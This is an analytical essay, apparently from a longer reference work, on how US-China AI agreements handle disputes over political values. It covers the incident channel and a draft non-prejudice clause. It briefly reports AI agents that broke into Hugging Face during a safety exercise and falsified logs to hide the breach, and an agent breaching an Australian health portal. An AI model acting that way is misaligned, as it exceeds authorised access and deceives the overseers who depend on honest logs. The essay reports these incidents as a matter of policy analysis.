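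In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which originally limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each. The treaty contains nothing about ideology, and what counted as a missile site did not depend on either country's political system. It stayed in force through disputes over Angola and the Middle East, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Leaving out ideology may not fully explain why it lasted, since satellites could check compliance and it suited both countries to avoid an expensive competition.

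### What China signed at Bletchley and avoided at Seoul

In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration about the risks of advanced AI. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and pledged to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers.

The signatories did not leave values out entirely. Human rights appear in a long list of matters that governments need to address, between a reference to existing international work and terms such as fairness, accountability and privacy. Democracy does not appear. The signatories recognized that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which lets each government regulate as its own system requires. They also named disinformation as a risk that advanced AI might increase.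 Beijing and Washington could both accept this because nobody had to decide whose statements counted as disinformation.

The declaration led to a regular international scientific report on AI safety under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its advisory panel included a Chinese nominee. China had a smaller part in the practical work. On the summit's second day, a group of mostly Western governments, without China, agreed with leading AI companies to test new models before release. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten governments and the European Union adopted a declaration with language about protecting "democratic values". China attended but did not join that declaration or the broader ministerial statement that accompanied it.

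The testing group had already left China out at Bletchley, where the joint text did not contain the word "democratic", so that word may not explain China's later exclusion. Security is at least as likely an explanation, because testing a rival's models reveals their weaknesses.

### Who declined the Paris statement

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty signatories, including China, India, France and the European Union, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain declined. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The US government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that American AI would remain free of ideological bias and that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

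The Paris text endorses neither liberal democracy nor one-party rule. Many European officials probably saw "inclusive" and "sustainable" as neutral words, or at least harmless ones. But the Trump administration was then removing diversity and climate programmes from federal policy, and its officials associated the same words with one side of a domestic political fight. The previous administration would probably have signed. Negotiators who try to leave values aside therefore cannot rely on avoiding the words that offended the other side last time, because an election can make new words offensive.

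After President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to explain why. An American official might have cited the moral responsibility of an elected president, and a Chinese official the party's command of the armed forces, and both could still have accepted the statement.

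The pledge also ruled out little, since nobody had shown that either country planned to let a computer launch nuclear weapons. The leaders did not say how far the principle reaches. A person might control the final decision but rely on an AI system's report of an incoming attack, with a few minutes to decide whether the report is right. The pledge set aside the dispute over political values because the two were unrelated, and it left the harder military questions open.

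### A convention that writes democracy in

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 European states, instead wrote values into its convention on AI. The convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, commits parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first signatories. China did not take part in the negotiations, so it could join only by invitation after the convention comes into force, and only if all existing parties consent.

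Even these governments had to work around their disagreements. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each party may either apply the convention's obligations directly to other private companies or deal with them by other means. The United States had pressed for this flexibility. The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

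The convention therefore leaves out much of what an AI pact between rivals would have to cover. Its parties largely agree on political values, but this did not make them willing to open their armed forces to one another's scrutiny. Rivals may find it easier to agree on a narrow military text that omits values than friends do to agree on a broad text that includes them. The Lima sentence deals with nuclear weapons, which the convention does not cover.

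The documents use five techniques, some of them in combination.

| Technique | Clearest example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Silence on values | Lima statement, 2024 | The agreed subject turns out to involve values after all |
| Parallel statements | Shanghai Communiqué, 1972 | The two language versions drift apart |
| Shared general principles | US-Soviet Basic Principles, 1972 | Each side reads its own doctrine into the words |
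| Reference to national circumstances | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | A party can use it to excuse almost any policy |
| Exemptions | Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The most dangerous uses fall outside the text |

Parallel statements come closest to the first paragraph of Article IV, because they record that signing changes nobody's position. None of the five has the effect of the second paragraph, which prevents later conduct from supporting or weakening a territorial claim. After the Shanghai Communiqué, the United States and China kept treating arms sales, visits and official phrases as evidence about Taiwan's status, and each protested when the other seemed to gain by them.

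### One dialogue, two names

Fudan University traces the 2026 dialogue to an earlier attempt that began with the meeting between Biden and Xi near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials from both countries then met in Geneva in May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), they exchanged perspectives on their approaches to AI safety. The two governments had done roughly the same in Shanghai, but in Geneva they did not publish the two approaches side by side. The Chinese delegation included the Cyberspace Administration, which had issued the rules on core socialist values in AI services the year before.

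The newsletter AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with preparing the ground for the nuclear pledge in Lima, but notes that the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks for the next two years. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that, after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

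In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the American researchers MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiated commitments, on subjects such as cyberattacks, misuse of AI to make weapons, and unreliable systems. They wanted to exclude export controls, policy on open-source models, and access to American models. These are commercial and strategic disputes, so they seem to have worried more that the talks would fail over chips than over free speech.

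The first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. The Chinese commerce ministry said the two sides held it under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired it together, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). This arrangement may help because trade officials are used to bargaining with governments whose politics they dislike, but a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt talks about AI accidents.

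The two governments announced the results separately at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews, prints the key sentences from both announcements, which match almost word for word. Both provide for a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. But the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", or SI, and names the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese State Council calls it AI and names the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026".

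Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to replace it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported this as an agreement by both sides. The new term does not appear in the Chinese text or in *Urgent* (2026), the announcement of the dialogue by the state news agency Xinhua. Each government seems to have kept its own name for the technology, as the rivals on the Antarctic Peninsula did with Graham Land and Tierra San Martín.

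The two names are harmless while the governments only exchange views, but they would matter in a text with obligations. A smaller difference between English and Chinese wording caused the trouble over "acknowledges" in 1979. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, which may not yet exist, whereas the White House uses "SI" for AI of every kind. If a future English text limited what the parties may do with SI, a lawyer could argue that it did not cover an ordinary model, while the Chinese version would cover every model.

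### What the dialogue leaves out

The negotiators of the September texts left values out, seemingly with little effort. R. David Edelman, an American participant in an older, unofficial dialogue, explained in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) why rivals can talk in this way. He said these discussions on AI and national security, which Brookings and Tsinghua University have led for seven years, rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust. He thought the wider political relationship had always been one of the main obstacles to progress.

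Disagreement about government has already come up indirectly. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, responded to the September announcement by warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan quotes him, and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Chinese commentators want something closer to global governance. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed possible topics for the next session in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. One was to place AI governance in a wider framework that gives more countries a say, on the grounds that models may endanger public safety and deepfakes may damage social trust.

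The two political systems disagree about social trust. A government that treats criticism of the ruling party as a threat to public order could regard much truthful material as damaging to social trust. The proposal puts deepfakes next to escaped models as though both were technical risks, and a negotiator who accepted the heading might agree to more than intended. Military use and mass surveillance, which The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists as possible flashpoints, raise the same difficulty from the American side.

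So far, though, chips have caused more friction than values. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Leaving values out of the dialogue did nothing to settle that dispute, in which each government wants to prevent the other from gaining a lead. The Antarctic Treaty froze the dispute that states were having, whereas a freeze on the dispute over AI values would not address the one over chips.

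### What counts as an incident

The incident channel is the most practical part of the September agreement, but neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what notice each side would give the other. According to Stan, the American proposal before the summit was an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats.

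Two incidents had shown the need for this. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither victim was Chinese, but Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, said that if such agents had entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government could have assured the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

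Several specialists suggested thresholds to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, and said both leaders should learn quickly of an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons.

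Chan's threshold has the advantage here of leaving out political content. If a foreign chatbot told millions of Chinese users about events that the authorities censor, Beijing might call it a serious incident, but it would not qualify under a test of hospitals closed or money lost. The Americans proposed a test of "threat to national security", which lets each government decide for itself what qualifies and could bring in the whole dispute over values through the hotline. Chinese law defines national security very broadly, and American officials have also stretched the term.

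Cold War governments defined more precisely which events required notice. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon that could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised advance notice of planned missile launches beyond its territory in the other's direction. Officers in both countries could tell whether such an event had happened without making a political judgment. AI incidents are harder to describe because an agent may leave no physical evidence and the company that runs it may not notice for days.

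Triolo therefore argued that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot pass on incidents it does not know about. The two governments would then need technical staff at each end of the line and an agreed threshold. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an incident would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer the line. The last question matters because in February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

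This example uses invented figures to show when a government would use the channel. Suppose one of its companies loses control of an AI agent, which enters a network in the other country. Reporting this would do the government 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and disclosed secrets. If it stays silent, there is a probability *q* that the other government will mistake the intrusion for an attack, which would do each of them 20 units of harm. The expected harm from silence is therefore 20*q*, so the government reports when *q* is greater than 0.1.

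Suppose the other government may treat the report as a confession and use it to justify sanctions, so that the loss from reporting rises to 6. The threshold for *q* then rises to 0.3, and governments keep secret every incident with a 10 to 30 per cent chance of misunderstanding, which they would previously have reported through the channel. Triolo similarly said that the channel's durability would depend on how the parties protect sensitive information. Governments would also have to agree on what a report does not prove, and the September texts, as both sides published them, contain no such agreement.

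### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the American aims most fully on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries and said their approaches "will not always converge". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he also said the channel would let either side warn the other promptly.

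This is closer in tone to the Shanghai Communiqué than to the Basic Principles. Bessent did not claim that the differences were no obstacle or promise common principles, but he did not list the differences either, and an exchange on testing might soon run into them. Two laboratories can compare how they test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon. But if the American side brought its tests for Communist Party narratives, or the Chinese side its checks for content that undermines national unity, they would be comparing their political views.

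Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, that the US–China AI dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. This would move the dialogue from exchanging views to discussing duties. Duties about procedure, such as running a test and keeping the results, would be easier for the two countries to share than duties about what a model may say.

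Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) took from Xinhua, Xi called for more coordination against the safety risks of AI and for always keeping it under human control. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that the Chinese side also reported a pledge to cooperate more on AI, and that Washington had not yet published its own account.

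The next day Bessent described something more definite on American television. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first promise would cover a missile-defence system that fires on an incoming drone within seconds, but the second probably would not. Both go well beyond the nuclear pledge of 2024, but that pledge appeared in both governments' accounts of the Lima meeting, while the evidence for this one is mainly Bessent's interview.

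Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. This was still a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

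"Guardrails" and "human control" could be misunderstood as "restraint" was in 1972. Both governments could sincerely endorse the terms and later discover that they meant different things by them. A Chinese official might think human control includes the party's control over what models tell the public. An American official would call that censorship, and might think human control means only that an operator can switch a system off. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought that even September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

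The leaders' meeting was separate from the working session promised in the September texts. United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the working session. As of 28 November, it was still unclear whether the officials had met that day and, if so, what they had agreed. The first thing to look for in any published result is a definition of an incident, because writing one would force the two governments to choose between criteria both can measure and wording they can only both approve of.

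## A draft non-prejudice clause for an AI pact, tested on five cases

A shared definition of an AI incident would remove one source of misunderstanding between Washington and Beijing, but either government could still present the other's signature as approval of its political system. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts of the May 2026 summit and finds that they meant different things by stability. Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine, which Liu calls "a mutually useful ambiguity". The ambiguity stops being useful when one government holds the other to its own reading. Lawyers guard against that with a non-prejudice clause, and Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty is a model for one.

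### The draft

The text below is this reference's own illustration, and no government has proposed it.

> 1. No Party may treat the signing of this Pact, or compliance with it, as
>
> (a) a surrender of any Party's position on the political values AI systems should serve;
>
> (b) an acceptance of another Party's position on those values; or
>
> (c) a promise to stop stating one's own position or criticizing another's.
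>
> 2. No test, inspection, notice or exchange of information under this Pact supports or weakens any Party's position on those values. No Party may use information it obtained only through this Pact as evidence for or against such a position.

Paragraph 1 follows Article IV closely, except for the promise in (c). Nobody in 1959 doubted that Argentina would keep asserting its sovereignty, but a government that dislikes foreign criticism might claim that an AI pact forbids it.

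Paragraph 2 departs further from the model. Article IV applies to whatever the parties do in Antarctica. An equally broad AI clause would apply to everything that governments, companies and users do with AI anywhere, so the draft covers only acts under the pact. The draft also omits Article IV's ban on new and enlarged claims. Under such a ban, a country could not change its policy on free speech after an election, and few governments could make or keep such a promise.

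The sentence on information replaces that rule. Antarctic inspectors learned little that was useful in the argument over territory, but a tester who examines a foreign model may learn a good deal about its politics. The word "only" leaves governments free to criticize what they find in a model that anyone can download.

### What the existing proposals contain

Draft AI treaties have given this problem little attention. One of the longest, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. The draft has the same limits on training as the MIRI plan, and none of its fifteen articles protects a party's position on political values.

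The closest wording is in Article XII, which lets states attack another country's AI facilities as a last resort. They may not use the attack as a pretext for regime change or for taking territory, and the parties agree not to construe a measured attack as aggression. Like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, this limits what governments may infer from an act. But it concerns the use of force, and a government that feared for its political system would not be much reassured by a promise about its attackers' motives. Scher and colleagues do acknowledge the political risk in their plan, which they say "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though fewer than the present race does.

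Another approach protects a government's independence by letting it leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states will prefer an agreement with a plausible way out, because their assessment of AI may change quickly, and recommends four months' notice. That suits a government that has changed its mind about the danger, but it does little for one that wants the limits on training and objects only to what its signature implies, since leaving would mean losing those limits.

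### A joint test for biological weapons capability

Suppose American and Chinese officials agree to test whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. MacCarthy and Schonander favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" work. Each side would test its own models and explain its methods, and neither would make its tests conditional on the other's. Under the *Tentative Draft*, officials of an international agency would run the tests at the agency's sites or in monitored data centres. Governments might receive a summary but would not get access to one another's models.

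The draft clause deals with nearly all the political issues in either arrangement. Under it, an American who signs a report on what a Chinese model knows about pathogens does not approve the model's silence on other subjects, and a Chinese official who adopts an American test does not accept American ideas about what else a model should answer.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so testers who want to know what a model can do often need a version that refuses less. Chinese developers also have to keep their models off certain political subjects, which such a version might discuss freely. A tester could then embarrass Beijing by publishing the answers. The rule on information forbids this, and an agreed list of test questions would make it harder to do.

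The open questions are technical, such as how much help counts as dangerous and who has the staff to measure it. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, report that the main American testing center has an annual budget of $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no equivalent body and divides the work among several ministries. Neither the American nor the Chinese government gains much from setting aside value disputes here, because the results of a test of pathogen knowledge don't affect censorship or free speech.

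### Notice that an agent has broken into foreign systems

Suppose that an American company's agent enters a Chinese hospital network and Washington reports it through the incident channel. Under the clause, Beijing could not cite the notice as proof that private companies in a democracy cannot control AI. That protection is worth having, but Washington would worry more about sanctions. In the earlier example, a government reported an incident once the chance of misunderstanding reached 0.1, and fear of sanctions raised that threshold to 0.3. The draft clause would leave the threshold at 0.3, because Beijing would be responding to the damage and not to a political position. The pact would need a separate sentence stating that a notice is not an admission of responsibility.

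The clause also does not cover what the agent took. If the agent copied a list of banned words from a Chinese regulator's server, the rule on information would not apply, because Washington would have obtained the list through the break-in, not through the pact.

Lee and Hedlin raise a more basic obstacle, which is that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. Bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not require them to notify regulators. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report break-ins, but it is not a regulator and cannot require companies to use them. A non-prejudice clause has no effect if companies send no notices.

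For now, silence about responsibility favours the United States, since the agents that entered Hugging Face and the Australian health portal both ran on OpenAI models. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of new threats. China would therefore want something in return for a rule that giving notice is not an admission of fault, perhaps a duty to help repair the damage.

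### A safety evaluation that also scores political speech

The 2025 American evaluation of DeepSeek included both a security test and a political one. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task. This weakness should worry Chinese and American banks equally.

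But the evaluators had also counted Communist Party narratives in the models' answers. The center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, listed censorship beside security flaws as a possible risk to American national security in its announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The report described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. This political content gave any Chinese official who wanted to ignore the security finding an easy excuse.

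If the test had taken place under the draft clause, the evaluators could not have used what they learned only through the pact to judge the model's politics. They would have had to keep the security findings separate from any political assessment. This seems feasible, because NIST later reported another model's capabilities, those of DeepSeek V4, in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Engineers from both countries could argue about those scores without mentioning the party. The clause would not stop a separate political test, since the center can download DeepSeek's models without anyone's permission and paragraph 1(c) protects its right to criticize them.

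Beijing would gain most from silence in this case. A joint certificate would help Chinese companies sell a model abroad, and a buyer might take it as approval of everything the model does. American companies would gain less, because passing would not exempt them from China's content rules. To reduce this advantage, the certificate could list what the testers did not examine.

Some questions belong to both kinds of test. If a model refuses to discuss a disease outbreak because the authorities have not admitted it, the refusal is censorship, but it also endangers patients whose doctor relies on the model. The clause has no rule for classifying such questions. The testers would have to agree on them one by one, and they would probably leave out the hardest ones.

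### A government that calls dissent misuse

MacCarthy and Schonander recall that after the May summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries would work on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". He presumably meant criminals and terrorists, but the term also covers a group of exiled dissidents.

Chen Yixin's article, published that September in a magazine run by the Chinese internet regulator, shows how far the idea could stretch. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) quotes his warning that abuse of AI by adversaries could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". He mentioned deepfakes, AI-written text and social media bots that spread political rumours and incite social divisions. Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI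 and National Security* (2026) includes among the ministry's concerns persuasive, human-sounding text that is cheap enough to mass-produce.

Part of this would alarm any government. In Infobae's report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of a fake video of Xi making an announcement he never made. But a truthful leaflet that an exile writes with a chatbot's help could also fit Chen's description.

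Suppose the pact obliges parties to help one another prevent misuse but does not define the word, and Beijing asks Washington to have an American company close some exiles' accounts. Under the clause, the United States has not accepted that the exiles' leaflets are misuse. Beijing could reply that it is asking the United States to comply with a duty, not to agree about values, and the clause offers no way to settle that argument. Washington would refuse, but a smaller party that hosts exiles and depends on Chinese trade might comply. The United States could also exploit the undefined term, for example by calling it misuse when a Chinese student group uses AI to argue Beijing's case on Taiwan.

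Even a duty with a technical purpose can lead to the same quarrel. The *Tentative Draft* requires parties to offer asylum to people who report violations in good faith and to protect them from prosecution. If a Chinese engineer revealed a hidden data centre and also criticized the Communist Party, prosecutors could claim to be punishing only the criticism.

Leaving misuse undefined favours whichever government defines it most broadly, and the people harmed are not represented at the talks. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told Infobae that Beijing was making clear it would never trade political security for international safety agreements. If he is right, a text that protected dissidents inside China would end the negotiation. Negotiators could probably do no more than ensure that the pact doesn't help in pursuing dissidents abroad.

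### Exporting models with political leanings

In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, according to Asia Times. Anyone can download and adapt nearly all Chinese models, and MacCarthy and Schonander explain that China made them open to embed them in technical systems at home and abroad. The White House also encourages American companies to publish models, and its AI Action Plan cited their "geostrategic value".

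A country that builds its services on a foreign model may import some of the model's politics. The American center tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, in four languages. NIST reported that the model's answers matched about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, with little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. On this evidence, a user in Peru or Egypt would see few party narratives, while a Chinese speaker in Malaysia might see many. The test covered one model at one date and was designed to find Chinese leanings, not American ones.

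The draft clause barely applies to this case. A partnership between China and Kenya, for example, would not be an act under the pact, and Kenya might not be a party. If the drafters extended paragraph 2 to exports, Beijing could no longer cite its 28 partnerships as support for its views on how states should govern AI, but the models would stay in use and give the same answers. The clause's silence favors whichever country exports more. The importing countries get cheap tools, but their citizens have no say in a bargain between two exporters.

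### Why law cannot cancel influence

In the station game, *p* was the chance that anyone would count a station as evidence of title. Article IV brings *p* close to zero, which is possible because *p* depends on the parties' own decisions.

A model's influence on its users does not depend on whether governments recognise that influence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 million people outside China use a Chinese model, that 5 per cent of them ask it about a contested political subject in a given year, and that its answers change the minds of 2 per cent of those who ask. The model would then have changed 200,000 people's minds. Washington and Beijing could agree that these changes do not count, but those people would still vote, teach and write according to their new beliefs.

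The difference grows over time. The claimants' old maps and charters would survive the end of the Antarctic Treaty, but nobody could restore what a population believed before an AI pact came into force. Some of those people might by then be the officials who decide their country's position, so influence can change the positions the clause is meant to preserve.

There are two reasons not to exaggerate this. The NIST figures measure what models write, not what readers come to believe, and people may discount a chatbot's politics as they discount a state broadcaster's. Governments have also long tried to persuade foreign publics. American stations broadcast to Soviet listeners while both governments kept the 1972 missile-defence treaty, which did not cover broadcasting. Such influence would make a pact fail only if the pact's terms depended on stopping it.

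### Whether governments could freeze influence directly

If law cannot cancel the effect of influence, the parties might try to hold that influence steady. To do so, they would have to limit one of the three quantities in the example.

| What the parties would hold steady | How they could check it | Why they might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The number of foreign users | Contracts and download counts | Anyone can copy a published model, and both governments want their companies to sell abroad |
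| The political subjects that models discuss | Test questions on an agreed list | Silence suits the government that wants people to avoid the subject |
| The slant of the answers | Repeated tests in each language | Governments would have to control what companies' models say |

A ban on political subjects is easy to write and test, but it would adopt one side's answer to the dispute. The American order on federal purchases also requires models to answer factual questions accurately, which they could not do on a banned subject.

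The governments could limit slant without agreeing on which answers are slanted, because a standstill restricts only change. Each government could write and seal its own list of statements it objects to, then count how often the other country's models repeat them. Neither would have to accept the other's list as fair. Each count would have to stay where it was on the day the pact began, much as Article IV leaves each claim where it stood without judging it.

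The counting is feasible if the lists of questions are long. If a model repeats an objectionable statement in answer to 7 of 100 questions one year and 10 of 100 similar questions the next, chance could easily produce the difference. If the figures were 70 and 100 out of 1,000, an unchanged model would show a gap that large only about once in sixty comparisons.

Other difficulties would remain even with good statistics. The lists would not cover events after the pact began, the ones governments would most want to shape. Developers release new models every few months, and companies in third countries adapt the published ones, so it would be unclear whose model had changed. American courts would probably not let the government order a company to keep its political answers constant. Above all, the standstill would accept present levels of censorship as the baseline, so a government that objects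 to a score of 26 per cent would be promising not to object until the score reached 30.

### Narrowing the pact

It seems better to keep influence out of the pact than to write rules for it. Two additions to the draft would mostly keep it out.

> 3. Giving notice under this Pact is not an admission of responsibility for the incident.
>
> 4. The duties in this Pact apply only to the dangers listed in its annex. No Party has to restrict political speech or identify a speaker at another Party's request.

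The annex could begin with the dangers that MacCarthy and Schonander propose for discussion: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. The pact would then cover the biological test and the notice of a break-in, but not exports or the political half of an evaluation. Beijing could no longer use the word "misuse" to reach exiles abroad, although it could still punish people at home.

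Paragraph 4 is not neutral between a government and its critics, because it protects only critics who are already beyond the government's reach. It also would not satisfy anyone who thinks political influence is the most serious danger AI poses. But people inside China would be no worse off than without a pact, and a pact that tried to protect them would probably never be signed.

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend an exchange without commitments, in which paragraphs 2 to 4 would serve little purpose. Paragraph 1 would still be useful, since a government can quote a joint statement as easily as a treaty.

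Narrowing works less well when the parties have to decide how long the limits should last. Finke points out that to set a good condition for relaxing a limit on AI development, governments would have to agree on the reason for the limit as well as the limit itself. Reasons could include AI escaping human control, military instability, engineered pandemics and unemployment. A Chinese negotiator could add threats to political security, which would reopen the values dispute. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organization founded at its start would set the conditions, but the argument would then move to that organization.

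The parties could avoid the argument for longer by tying any relaxation to test results that both sides can reproduce. But Finke warns that the conditions easiest to verify tend to measure risk less accurately. Keeping values out this way would therefore mean accepting a cruder test of whether AI had become safe.

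## Conditions that helped the Antarctic Treaty and are missing in AI

Careful drafting can keep a dispute over values out of an AI agreement, but it cannot make governments want an agreement. The twelve governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty had advantages that did not come from its drafting. The land had little economic value, nobody had armed it, and the governments ran the stations themselves.

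Critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons raise similar points. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI has uses across the whole economy, that some AI work is hard to detect, and that private companies do much of it. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy won't work for AI. The same is true of the Antarctic comparison, but the lesson depends on the kind of pact, because a limit on AI training may need conditions that a hotline does not.

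### What there was to win

American officials in the 1950s cared about the sea passage north of the Antarctic Peninsula and wondered about minerals, but they did not expect the continent to decide the Cold War. By contrast, at a ceremony for a new chip factory in Phoenix on 4 December 2026, President Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his term for AI. According to RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026), he added that the United States had a good lead and would keep it.

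Antarctica may be worth more than anyone knew in 1959. Muhammad Irfan Sadik's *The Frozen Continent and the Drowning Global South*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, cites a Russian estimate of 511 billion barrels of oil, and the freeze on claims has held since that estimate was reported. This is a weak reply to the objection about stakes, because nobody has drilled to check the estimate and any income from the oil would be decades away, whereas AI already earns money and is used to find weaknesses in computer networks.

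*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumption behind the usual case for racing to build superintelligence also makes racing extremely dangerous. The assumption is that the first state to have superintelligence could defeat any other, even one with nuclear weapons. If this is true, rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it finishes. Losing control of the system would also threaten the state that built it, and whoever controlled the system would have more power at home than courts or legislatures could check.

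They conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to. The race to build stations in Antarctica was a prisoner's dilemma. These invented payoffs to one of two states show the difference.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| This state races alone | 6 | 2 |
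| Only the rival races | −5 | −5 |
| Both race | −3 | −3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains 2 more by racing than by holding back, whatever its rival does. In the trust dilemma, racing while the rival holds back brings only 2, because of the danger of attack or loss of control. If *r* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 9*r* − 5 and racing is worth 5*r* − 3, so the state should hold back when *r* is above 0.5. An AI pact cannot remove the reward for building a better model, the way Article IV removed the reward for building a new station, but inspection can raise *r*.

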